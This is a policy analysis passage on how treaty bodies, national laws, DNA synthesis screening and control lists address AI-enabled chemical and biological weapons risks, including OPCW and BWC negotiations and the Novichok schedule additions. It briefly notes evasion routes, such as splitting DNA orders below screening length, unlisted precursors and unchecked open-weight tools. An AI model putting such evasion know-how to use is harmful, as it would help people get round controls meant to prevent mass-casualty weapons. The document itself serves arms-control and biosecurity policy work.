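Chemists plan how to make a molecule using retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from the molecule they want to simpler ingredients. AI tools trained on large collections of known reactions can now suggest these routes, along with reagents and reaction conditions. The OPCW group concluded that such tools can make planning quicker and less dependent on expertise. But it also listed other obstacles that have held back illicit production, including the need for practical experience in fixing failed reactions and for access to ingredients and specialised equipment. A planning tool may offer advice on fixing failed reactions, but it does not supply the ingredients or the equipment.

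Some companies sell the tools to large firms as part of their internal systems, while others offer them online with little or no check on who uses them. Anyone can run the open-source versions on their own computer and so avoid a company's checks.

The group distinguishes cloud laboratories, which carry out customers' instructions remotely, from self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system also chooses the next experiment. Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but the group expects them to spread as standard parts and commercial services become available. It cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories.

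Someone who combined planning software with a remote laboratory could in principle have a complex molecule made without handling any ingredients. Authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. The group therefore emphasizes controls by the laboratory's operator, such as identity checks and records of the jobs customers submit. It also cites a review that describes the safety and security concerns as manageable, as long as operators prepare for them and people remain accountable.

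The group expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly in what people do online. Its examples include:

- questions about highly toxic or listed chemicals without a legitimate purpose
- repeated or escalating risky requests
- attempts to hide a user's identity when making sensitive requests
- rapid development of new ingredients or intermediate compounds without a clear commercial or scientific reason.

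None of these proves a hostile purpose. Drug companies also develop new compounds quickly and have commercial reasons to keep their work secret. The records belong to the companies that run the tools, not to the OPCW, and a model on a private computer may leave no record that anyone else can see. A list of indicators would therefore be most useful to companies and national authorities. The group proposes workshops with experts from member states to develop the list, and wants the OPCW to keep revising it.

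The group relied mainly on published research and expert presentations for its findings on synthesis and automation. It reported no experiment comparable to the 2025 trial with novices in biology, so these findings give a well-informed account of where the risks may lie but do not estimate their size.

### The recommendations and the treaty text

The group made 16 recommendations under five headings.

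| Heading | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Keep assessing AI, and build the OPCW's own ability to evaluate automated laboratories |
| Outreach and engagement | 4 | Work with AI developers, journals and safety bodies; keep a list of synthesis-planning vendors; develop indicators of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process declarations, improve checks and help identify chemicals |
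| Organisational readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists, build a secure chatbot, train inspectors with simulations, and study chemicals related to known warfare agents |
| Capacity building | 2 | Train member states, and pair those with advanced AI capabilities with those still developing them |

Half of these recommendations, the ones on verification and readiness, are about the OPCW's own use of AI. Only the pairing scheme explicitly gives member states a task. The vendor list comes closest to addressing private companies. OPCW staff would use it to identify tools that are open to anyone without checks, tell the companies that supply them about the convention and encourage those companies to adopt safeguards. A company that ignored the advice would face no penalty from the OPCW.

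The group did not propose any change to the convention's text or annexes, or recommend new declaration duties or restrictions on AI models. It stated that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thought the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

The group suggested that the OPCW use AI to look for ways of making chemical weapons from ingredients not listed in the treaty's schedules, which might reveal "blind spots" in verification. A government could then cite the results in a proposal to update the schedules.

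The group's terms of reference did not cover whether the convention needed amending, so its work is not evidence that it considered the present text adequate. Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe that work as scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the Director-General and member states.

The general purpose criterion already covers unlisted poisons, including any designed with AI. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The Director-General relied on the criterion in response, saying that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, "regardless of its origin or method of production".

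### Responses at the OPCW

The Director-General published the group's report before its formal approval to give member states information as a basis for discussion. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (10 March 2026), the advisory board still had to adopt the report, and he would then have to endorse it.

The Executive Council discussed the subject that week. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists a briefing by the Secretariat and statements from 18 delegations, including China, Russia and the United States, but no decision on AI.

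The European Union welcomed the report. Hotchkiss and Mousannif had presented continuous monitoring as essential, and Attas (2026), in *Statement of the European Union*, also called for experts to assess AI continuously. He said the EU was ready to make further voluntary payments to support the scientific work.

India (2026) was more reserved. It "took note" of the recommendations, which is weaker than "welcomed" in diplomatic language, and asked for consultations among member states on how to carry them out. It wanted the consultations to cover the cost and the possible effects on the Secretariat's structure and priorities, and it insisted on human oversight and data security. It also wanted lower technical barriers so that all members could benefit from AI, much as the Rabat conference had urged.

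India's concerns are reasonable, since new specialists and secure computer systems cost money and members' declarations contain confidential information. Voluntary payments would let some work start before all members agree on a budget, but they would give donors more influence over which projects go first. Neither India nor the EU asked for a change to the convention.

### The science mechanism proposed for the BWC

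At their 2022 review conference, BWC members decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and technology and asked the BWC Working Group to recommend how it should operate. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes the negotiations in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. The convention's support unit circulated a revised draft with all of that week's changes on 27 August.

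Under the draft, a Review Group would discuss scientific developments and report to members every year. Each review conference would also receive a compilation covering the previous five years. This schedule is a compromise between governments that wanted timely annual reports and others that wanted only the review conference to consider them. The mechanism would also have a Reporting Committee and could set up working groups for a fixed period, much as the OPCW does.

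Members had reached the following positions when Guthrie last reported on each point.

| Part of the mechanism | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives | Agreed |
| Topics for the Review Group | Agreed |
| Annual reports and a five-year compilation | Agreed |
| Temporary working groups | Agreed |
| Composition of the Reporting Committee, including how to fill vacancies | Agreed |
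| Appointment of the mechanism's officers | Mostly agreed, with two disputed passages, one of them about consensus |
| Regional and gender balance in selecting experts | Open |
| Undeclared conflicts of interest | Open |
| Role of consensus | Open, and set aside by the chair |
| Role of the annual meeting of members | Open, and set aside by the chair |

These agreements are provisional. Negotiators accept individual paragraphs on the assumption that they will later accept the whole report, and if they don't, no one is bound by the paragraphs they accepted. The draft also pairs the science mechanism with one for international cooperation and assistance, and negotiators have kept the two texts parallel. A dispute about funding the cooperation mechanism could therefore delay the science mechanism.

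The support unit calculated that members had agreed on 93.5% of the whole draft report, either formally or in informal talks. That figure may overstate their progress, because the hardest questions remain and informal agreement does not always last. On the first day of the August session, delegations refused to confirm several paragraphs that they had accepted informally.

The Working Group has five days of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants the 2027 review conference to be able to put its decisions into effect at once. He warned that if the conference only started another process, members might have to wait until the next review conference in 2032.

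### The Trieste trial

In February 2024, 38 participants met in Trieste to try out a mechanism of this kind, with AI as the test subject. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of some 150 science academies, organised the two-day meeting with the US National Academies. The mechanism has two stages, and the partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* calls it a "hybrid". A body open to experts from all member states first gathers information, and then a smaller body examines it. The organisers had held the first stage online in November 2023. The Review Group and Reporting Committee in the current BWC draft appear to divide the work in a similar way.

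In Trieste the participants heard three briefings and then split into two groups. Each group discussed how AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security. Protein design was the participants' most immediate concern, and they suggested that a temporary working group of biologists and AI specialists study it. They also proposed a primer on AI for member states and a regular place for AI on a future advisory body's agenda. They did not try to write formal recommendations.

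Their report included some contradictory views. Participants suggested that AI could either narrow or widen the gap between richer and poorer countries. According to the report, the more hopeful discussion had left out the resources needed to adopt and maintain the tools. Participants also warned that concern about AI might distract governments from traditional biological threats, which may be easier for an attacker to use. A government deciding how to spend a limited budget would learn more from these disagreements than from compromise wording that hid them.

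The organisers considered the trial a success, and it showed that scientists from many countries could agree on an account of a complicated subject in two days. But it left out the politically difficult parts. The organisers chose the participants, speakers could not be quoted by name, and no government had to accept the result. The Trieste discussions also repeated many points from the online meeting, so it is uncertain how much this second stage added.

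### Choosing experts and reaching agreement

The OPCW's working group shows the advantage of consensus among experts. If 15 people from 14 states all support a finding, a government cannot easily dismiss it as the view of a rival. But the Director-General set up that group and chose its chair, and its members worked together for a year. If a larger BWC body with experts nominated by governments also required consensus, one expert could block a finding that was inconvenient for their government. Serving as an individual may not give much protection to an expert whose career depends on that government.

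The BWC's experts could instead seek consensus and record their differing views when they don't reach it, as the participants in Trieste did. Governments would lose little, because they would still decide whether to act on the advice. A strict consensus rule for scientists would give governments two chances to block the same conclusion, first in the technical report and then in the decision based on it.

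Members also disagree about how to choose the experts. In August, Niger proposed that the selection reflect "equitable geographical representation", so that regional balance would be achieved and not just aimed for. According to CBW Events, the United States was the only delegation not to join a consensus on the disputed wording about geography and gender. Regional balance makes advice more credible to governments that suspect rich countries of using security as a reason to restrict technology. But it may also make it harder to recruit specialists in the most advanced AI systems, whose developers are in a few countries. The OPCW, however, managed to combine technical knowledge with broad membership.

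Conflicts of interest are a particular problem in advice on AI because many of the people who know the tools best work for the companies that sell them. An employee of a synthesis-planning company sat on the OPCW group that recommended monitoring such companies. The group needed people who understood the products, and the employee's membership does not suggest wrongdoing, but it shows why disclosing such ties matters.

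BWC members agree that experts should serve in their personal capacity, but have not agreed on what should happen if an expert hides a relevant interest, or whether the state that nominated the expert should share the blame. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, argues that experts already take declarations of interest seriously because their reputations are at risk. That is probably true of scientists who want further appointments, but less so of someone acting on a government's instructions. Publishing the declarations would help in both cases, because other governments could then check them.

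### Keeping pace with AI

The OPCW working group's report came out twenty months after the Director-General announced the group. For drafting, the group used an AI model that Anthropic released only after the group's last full meeting, and developers have since released several newer generations. The group concluded that no single assessment can remain sufficient, and recommended some combination of regular reviews by OPCW staff, expert meetings and specialised groups within the advisory board.

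The Trieste participants' findings about the limits of design tools were also soon out of date, because researchers reported working viruses with AI-written genomes about a year and a half later. Meyer mentioned reports of AI-designed viruses when he opened the BWC session in August 2026.

Annual reports would be much better than reports every five years. A report written for the 2022 review conference would have predated ChatGPT, and the next would not have been due until 2027. With annual reports, members could have had an assessment of the virus research by 2026. They would still learn of new capabilities later than the developers and the scientists who test them. The participants in Trieste doubted that any approach to oversight could keep up.

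The answers to some questions, however, change more slowly. An advisory body could establish which steps still require a laboratory, what a remote laboratory's operator can see, and which kinds of evidence would show that an AI tool gives real help to a weapon maker. Its answers could remain useful after the models it examined were obsolete. It would also need a way to issue short updates on urgent developments between annual reports. The OPCW can ask its own scientific staff to prepare these updates, but the BWC's support unit is so small that members would have to rely on outside experts or pay for more staff.

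## Guidance documents and national laws that reach companies and laboratories

Private companies build most of the AI systems that worry treaty members, but the BWC, CWC and NPT bind only states. The OPCW cannot order a developer to test a model, and a BWC review conference cannot tell a laboratory to turn a customer away, but a government can do both under its own law. Treaty members therefore influence companies indirectly, by obliging one another to legislate and by agreeing on guidance about what the laws should contain.

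### Duties to legislate

Article IV of the BWC requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A state can prohibit these activities by making them crimes, but preventing them usually also requires licences, inspections or security checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens. Each government decides for itself which measures are necessary. Article IV does not mention assistance, so a member could satisfy its literal wording with a law that bans making biological weapons but not helping someone else make them.

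Article VII of the CWC is more exact. Members must prohibit people and companies on their territory from doing anything the convention prohibits states from doing. They must make these acts crimes, including when their citizens commit them abroad. Because the CWC bans states from helping anyone, in any way, to carry out prohibited activities, its members must also ban companies from giving such help. The NPT has no comparable article.

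The UN Security Council filled part of this gap by adopting Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The resolution binds every UN member, including those outside the treaties. States may not give any form of support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons, and from assisting or financing this. They must also control related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

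The resolution's ban on support largely closes the gap in BWC Article III on help to militant groups. The resolution also requires states to outlaw assistance, which Article IV does not mention. But it requires only "appropriate" and "effective" measures, and defines neither term. A Security Council committee collects national reports and helps states find assistance, but it cannot penalise a state whose laws are weak.

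### Models as "related materials"

Whether Resolution 1540 requires states to control AI models depends on its footnote defining "related materials". The definition covers "materials, equipment and technology" that could be used to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but only if relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements cover them or national control lists include them. Model weights can plausibly count as technology, and a biological design tool could clearly be used to design a weapon. The condition about treaties and lists is harder to meet, because none of the three treaties names AI models and export control lists cover only some software.

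The answer is therefore circular, because a type of model becomes a related material that a government has to control if the government puts it on its own control list, but the resolution doesn't oblige any government to list it. Someone could argue that a listing by one state creates a duty for all the others, since the footnote refers to national lists in general. Few governments would accept that another country's trade ministry could add to their obligations.

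The required controls also suit some models better than others. A company can secure weights that it keeps on its own servers and record who has access to them, but nobody can account for every copy of an open-weight model. Governments can still punish a person who uses a model to help terrorists without first settling these issues, because the duty to outlaw assistance applies whether or not the help involves related materials.

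### Making AI assistance a crime

Governments have asked for guidance on AI but have not yet agreed on what it should contain. OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) reports that participants from 28 member states at a meeting in Shanghai stressed the importance of AI guidelines aligned with the CWC. That November, a campaigners' statement to the CWC's annual conference, Kiyaei and Roul's *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), similarly called for international norms on permissible uses of AI in chemical industries. Neither document includes wording that a parliament could enact.

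Templates exist for the wider laws. VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such legislation, publishes a sample act for the BWC, and the OPCW has a legislation kit for the CWC. Both first appeared long before AI chatbots, and neither has legal force until a parliament enacts a version of it.

US criminal law is a useful template for an offence of assisting weapons development with AI. One federal statute punishes anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization" to develop or acquire a biological weapon. Another, passed in 1999, makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making one, if the offender intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans such a crime. Both laws apply to a person who uses AI to provide this help. A new model law could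 remove any doubt by explicitly covering the supply of AI models, their outputs or training data.

These offences require knowledge or intent, so they would apply to a scientist who adapts a model for a terrorist but not to a company whose chatbot answers a stranger's question. Without that requirement, they would also apply to textbook publishers. Regulation that requires developers to test their models and keep records is therefore a better way to address carelessness.

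Courts may also read a broad law narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the US law that implements the CWC against a woman who spread chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because it did not think Congress meant the law to cover a purely local crime. A parliament that wants an implementing law to cover AI models would be wise to name them explicitly.

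### Testing models and restricting data

The European Union's AI Act already obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A code of practice from July 2025 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers among the risks to assess. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way.

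The threshold fits chatbots better than biological design tools, most of which need far less computing and do one specialised job. A regulator would need another way to decide which of those tools to test. UNIDIR (2026) describes one option, a RAND index that grades the risk of AI-enabled biological tools such as protein-design algorithms. The index is meant to flag dangerous capabilities early without blanket restrictions on research. It has no legal status, but a government could refer to its grades in a regulation.

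Controls on data would act earlier, by keeping the most sensitive biological information away from people who might train a harmful model. GISAID, a database through which laboratories share influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. Those terms are a private contract, meant mainly to protect contributing scientists' credit. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for its Evo 2 genome model. No law required this, and since the weights are public, a skilled user can train the model further on viral genomes from open databases.

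Restricting old data would achieve little because it has already been widely copied. Controls make more sense for new experimental results, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus to spread. A government would still have to reconcile these controls with Article X of the BWC, in which states promise the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

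A person who designs a pathogen on a computer needs physical DNA or RNA to make it, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialised companies. Those companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, and many have done so voluntarily for years.

A US policy adopted on 5 November 2026 will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from government-approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders, and agencies will phase in the rules over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper based on reporting by the journal *Science*. The policy doesn't make it a crime to sell unscreened DNA, and a researcher with private money can still buy from an unapproved supplier.

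Biosecurity specialists who welcomed the policy also saw weaknesses in it. Screening applies to sequences of 50 base pairs (the units of DNA) or more, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back these many older machines, but they don't have to. Biologists can also modify existing organisms without ordering synthetic genes. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST, the standards agency in charge of enforcement, would get enough money.

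Screening software has mostly checked sequences for resemblance to listed pathogens and toxins, but an AI protein design tool may propose an unfamiliar sequence that does the same harm. According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), a US standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function. Screening by function is the right approach for AI-designed toxins, but it is much harder because nobody can reliably predict the function of every new protein. The government had promised guidance before the deadline but had not issued it by 2 October.

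There are at least two ways to extend the duty to screen to more customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to pass a law covering buyers without federal funding, and notes that draft text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects commercial pressure to help abroad. If foreign suppliers must screen to sell to American laboratories, many may screen all their orders, without any treaty negotiation. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and warns that regulated companies might gain too much influence over the rules.

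Suppliers in smaller countries can already use free screening tools. UNIDIR reports that IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, has developed an open-source screening mechanism that draws on more than fifty regulatory frameworks. Speakers at UNIDIR's August meeting thought such tools could help states carry out Article IV. Full coverage is still some way off. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the funder Sentinel Bio's target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Sentinel Bio also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, because a company can screen every order and still miss a dangerous one.

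### Rules for remote laboratories

Remote laboratories could adopt similar checks, as the OPCW's working group on AI suggested, but governments appear to have made few rules specifically for these laboratories. A rule the US Treasury proposed in October 2026 would instead restrict American investment in foreign biotechnology. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* lists "laboratory automation or cloud lab infrastructure" among the technologies covered, along with certain computational biology tools.

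The Treasury was taking comments until 7 December, so the proposal does not yet bind anyone. In its final form, it would regulate investors. That might slow the growth of some foreign laboratories, but a laboratory that found other investors could still accept an anonymous customer. A duty to check customers would have to come from the country where the laboratory operates or, for foreign customers of American firms, from a separate US law.

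### The Tianjin and Hague guidelines

Codes of conduct apply directly to scientists without waiting for legislation, but they depend on employers, professional societies and universities taking them seriously. The best-known codes connected with the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions have similar aims but different histories.

| | Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines | Hague Ethical Guidelines |
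|---|---|---|
| Related treaty | BWC | CWC |
| Year | 2021 | 2015 |
| Written by | Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership | Experts from more than 20 countries, with the OPCW's support |
| Content | Ten principles on matters such as ethics, research management, training and publication | Principles on matters such as safety, education, oversight and accountability |
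| Position of treaty members | No agreed endorsement, with the wording in dispute | No formal endorsement by the CWC's conference |
| Legal force | None | None |

Both codes predate ChatGPT. Their general principles apply to a biologist who trains a model, but the codes don't specify which tests a software engineer should run. They also depend on the engineer seeing the work as biology or chemistry.

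The Hague guidelines spread without the formal approval of treaty members. Chemists who met in Kuala Lumpur in 2016 used them as a basis for a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. Supporters of the Tianjin guidelines have instead tried to have them included in a BWC consensus document. Inclusion would give the guidelines more authority with governments, but seeking consensus also gives every member a chance to object.

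### "Endorse", "acknowledge" or "take note"

Members have argued over one sentence on the Tianjin guidelines through several drafts of the BWC Working Group's report. The October 2025 draft would have had members "welcome" the guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". The United States had favoured endorsing them at the 2022 review conference, but CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the country announced it could not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any others. Richard Guthrie gives this as an example of how domestic political change affects positions in Geneva.

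By August 2026 the draft used the weaker verb "acknowledge". The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and CBW Events reports that Russia opposed the deletion. Iran suggested "take note" instead. China replied that earlier text had used "endorse" and that it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". Guthrie's reports on the rest of the session mention no settlement.

In diplomatic usage, a government that endorses a document approves of its contents, while one that takes note of it only records that it exists. "Acknowledge" falls between the two. None of the three verbs would oblige a scientist or a state to follow the guidelines, so the dispute is about prestige and precedent. A Chinese university helped write the code, and a consensus endorsement would be a diplomatic success for China. Naming several codes in the same sentence would answer the objection the United States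 raised in December, though its later call for deletion suggests this may no longer be enough.

Members also disagreed over whether to label recommendations as voluntary. Western European delegations argued that a measure members are "encouraged" to take is already clearly optional, and that adding "voluntary" might weaken it. Russia wanted the text to separate obligations clearly from options. The label would matter in a paragraph on AI, because a company resisting regulation could quote the word "voluntary" to its own government.

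### From a guidance paragraph to a duty on a developer

The October 2025 draft's recommendations on new technologies do not name AI. The 2027 review conference could adopt a more specific paragraph, such as "States parties are encouraged to require developers to test AI models for capabilities that could assist activities prohibited by Article I." No government has proposed this wording. It would not bind anyone, but a government could then require this testing by law.

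In a country with one company that makes protein design software, officials would first compare the paragraph with existing law. They might find a ban on making biological weapons, passed when the country joined the BWC, and a licensing system for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Neither would apply to a company that only publishes software. A World Health Organization self-assessment tool could help with this review, since it takes a government through its rules on biological risk, calculates a score and identifies priorities.

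Parliament would then have to pass an act before the company had any legal duty. The act might cover any model trained on genetic or protein data from listed pathogens. It could require the developer to test the model before release and send the results to a regulator. If the model exceeded a set level of danger, the company would have to keep the weights private until the regulator approved its safeguards. A developer that skipped the tests could be fined, and one that falsified the results could be prosecuted.

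The act should leave the details of the tests to the regulator, which can revise them much faster than parliament can amend a law. If the company's next model proved able to redesign a known toxin so that DNA screening software no longer recognised it, the company could not publish the weights. It might still offer the tool online to identified researchers and keep a record of their requests. The government could report the new law in its annual confidence-building measures, which include a form on legislation, so that other members could copy it.

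The conference's paragraph adds little to this process legally, because Article IV already allows and arguably requires preventive laws. Its value is political, because a minister facing complaints from the company could reply that the BWC's other members have accepted the same expectation and that foreign competitors may soon face similar rules. However, the paragraph could not make those members act, and users in the country could still download an untested model from abroad.

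### Speed and uneven adoption

Guidance and national laws can take effect much faster than treaty amendments. The American DNA policy gave laboratories and suppliers less than a year to adjust. Rival governments can also adopt the same technical standard without signing an agreement. But these measures are easy to undo. A new administration can withdraw a policy as quickly as its predecessor issued it, and the United States reversed its position on the Tianjin guidelines in about three years.

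Adoption of national laws is also very uneven. By the OPCW's count, around 2020, more than twenty years after the CWC entered into force, about 120 of its 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures the convention requires, and more than 30 had not reported any. By 2022, some 185 states had sent at least one report to the Security Council's Resolution 1540 committee, but a report may describe very little legislation. The BWC has no comparable official count.

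Many governments that lack these laws are held back more by a shortage of lawyers and money than by opposition to the treaties. The OPCW is examining whether AI could check draft national laws against the basic measures. In the October 2025 draft, the chair of the BWC Working Group proposed enlarging the convention's support unit from four staff to seven and giving it resources to help members with national laws on request, though seven people could still help only a few governments at a time.

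The gaps matter more for some measures than for others. Testing laws in the few countries where the leading developers are based would cover most new frontier models even if no other country legislated. DNA suppliers and remote laboratories are easier to set up elsewhere, and a customer refused in one country can try another, so a few countries without rules can undermine the laws of the rest. Hopkins's idea of making screening a condition of access to the American market may therefore achieve more than further encouragement from Geneva.

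## Updating annexes, declaration forms and control lists

Companies and customs officers usually work from lists of the chemicals a plant must declare or the equipment that needs an export licence, rather than from the text of a treaty, and governments report to one another on standard forms. Governments can revise these lists and forms without amending a treaty, which makes them an attractive place to deal with AI. The CWC has a formal procedure for changing its annexes. The BWC has no annex, so its members could only revise the forms they use for confidence-building measures. Groups of supplier states maintain the export lists outside the treaties.

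### The CWC's simplified procedure

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes changing an annex much easier than amending the convention itself, which a single negative vote can prevent. Any member may propose a change by sending the text to the OPCW's Director-General, who forwards it to the other members and the Executive Council. The Director-General has 60 days to assess how the change would affect the rest of the convention. The Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adopting or rejecting it, and members then have another 90 days to object.

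If the Council recommends a change and no member objects, the change is approved, and no parliament has to ratify it. It takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council has recommended a different period.

An objection from one government stops this automatic approval and sends the proposal to the next session of the full conference, where members can still adopt it by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. A government can also object when the Council recommends rejection, which makes the full conference consider the proposal.

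The procedure applies to every change to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the three schedules, but only to administrative or technical changes to the other annexes. Members can't use it to change the rules on challenge inspections, or the parts of the Confidentiality Annex on handling secret information and protecting sensitive sites during inspections. New rules for challenge inspections of a company's AI models would therefore require a full amendment.

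An uncontested change can take up to 360 days, plus time for paperwork: 90 days for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before entry into force. The Director-General's 60 days fall within the Council's 90. A proposal submitted in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, could have taken effect in August 2026, by which time developers had released several newer generations of models. A delay of that length would make a list of named AI models useless. It does less harm to a list of chemicals, because their toxicity doesn't change.

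### The Novichok additions

Members have used this procedure to change the chemical schedules only once. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts the process, most of which took place while he was a policy officer at the OPCW. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identification of the chemical. On 30 June the same chemical caused a second, fatal poisoning in nearby Amesbury.

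No schedule listed the chemical. The OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into reports of such agents in 2011, but the published accounts contradicted one another and the advisers could not verify any of them. Members had no reliable description of the chemical to add to a schedule until after someone had used it.

In April 2018, Guatemala and Russia raised the possibility of changing the schedules, but the procedure cannot start until a member makes a formal proposal. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submitted one on 16 October.

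| Step | Deadline | What happened to the joint proposal | Days since submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | Issued on 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days | Adopted on 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Objections | 90 days after the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| Decision by the conference | Next session | Adopted on 27 November 2019 | 407 |
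| Notification of members | None | Sent on 10 December 2019 | 420 |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

Russia had distanced itself from the Council's decision in January without blocking it. It had also submitted a rival package of five additions on 30 November 2018. The OPCW's staff judged that one of the five did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1, and in February 2019 the Council voted to reject the whole package. In April Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi challenged the rejection of Russia's package, so the conference had to decide on both proposals.

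The two sides failed to merge their texts, but Russia revised its package and the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. Russia dropped its objection once the others had accepted its additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The OPCW (2020) confirmed when the changes would take effect and explained what members would have to declare. The changes added five families of compounds, according to Chemistry World, the first additions since the convention took effect in 1997. They include Novichoks and carbamates, another group of nerve agents, as Costanzi Research explains.

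The objections added about eight months to the timetable for an uncontested proposal. They also gave Russia bargaining power, even though it had no veto and the other members might have outvoted it. A government that disliked a proposal on AI could use the same tactic to add its own demands.

The updated schedules did not include the nerve agent used to poison Alexei Navalny in August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect. Kelle notes that the agent's structure combined features of several chemicals that members had just added. Using it as a poison was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, but a laboratory that made it would not have had to declare it as a scheduled chemical.

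### Forty thousand candidates

Nothing suggests that whoever made the Navalny poison used AI. Chemists could already design toxic chemicals that were not on a list, and AI makes the search for them faster. The best-known demonstration is still the 2022 study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose model generated some 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Members, who needed 600 days to add five families, could not evaluate so many candidates one by one, and listing them all would publish a catalogue of possible poisons.

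The 40,000 molecules were untested predictions, and even a very toxic molecule may be too unstable to store or too difficult to make. In its 2026 report on AI, the OPCW's working group says analysts should predict properties such as stability alongside toxicity when they assess a chemical's risk. Probably far fewer than 40,000 are plausible weapons, but there could still be many more than members could list individually.

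More recent work strengthens the warning. The working group reports that thousands of potential relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. Software for planning chemical synthesis has also improved since 2022 and might find ways to make a listed agent from unlisted ingredients. A schedule could then fail even for a chemical it names, because the ingredient purchases that usually alert the authorities would look innocent.

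The OPCW could run such searches itself, as the working group proposes, to help members decide which additions matter most. But the results would be sensitive, and a government that used them to propose an addition would have to send supporting information to every other member.

### Alternatives to naming chemicals

Members can list whole families of related chemicals, as they did in 2019, so that one entry covers many compounds that nobody has made yet, including ones that an AI model might propose. But the Navalny poison fell just outside the listed families, and wider families would start to include pesticides and medicines. Manufacturers would fight any entry that included a commercial product, because a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The rejection of Russia's first package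 also shows that the OPCW's staff will not support everything a government wants to add.

The general purpose criterion already bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those not on the schedules. Kelle recommended that members reaffirm and clarify the criterion at their 2023 review conference, which ended without an agreed final document. But the schedules still need to keep up, because the criterion is most useful once investigators have a suspicious chemical or a victim. It doesn't tell a company what to declare or an inspector which plant to visit. For those purposes, the OPCW needs something people can check before a crime occurs.

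Members could instead base declarations on what a facility is able to do. The CWC's Verification Annex already requires members to declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. An automated laboratory works with far smaller quantities, so a threshold in tonnes would miss it. A new category could cover any laboratory that synthesises chemicals on instructions from remote customers. The laboratory's owner would declare its equipment, the number of outside users and the checks on their identity.

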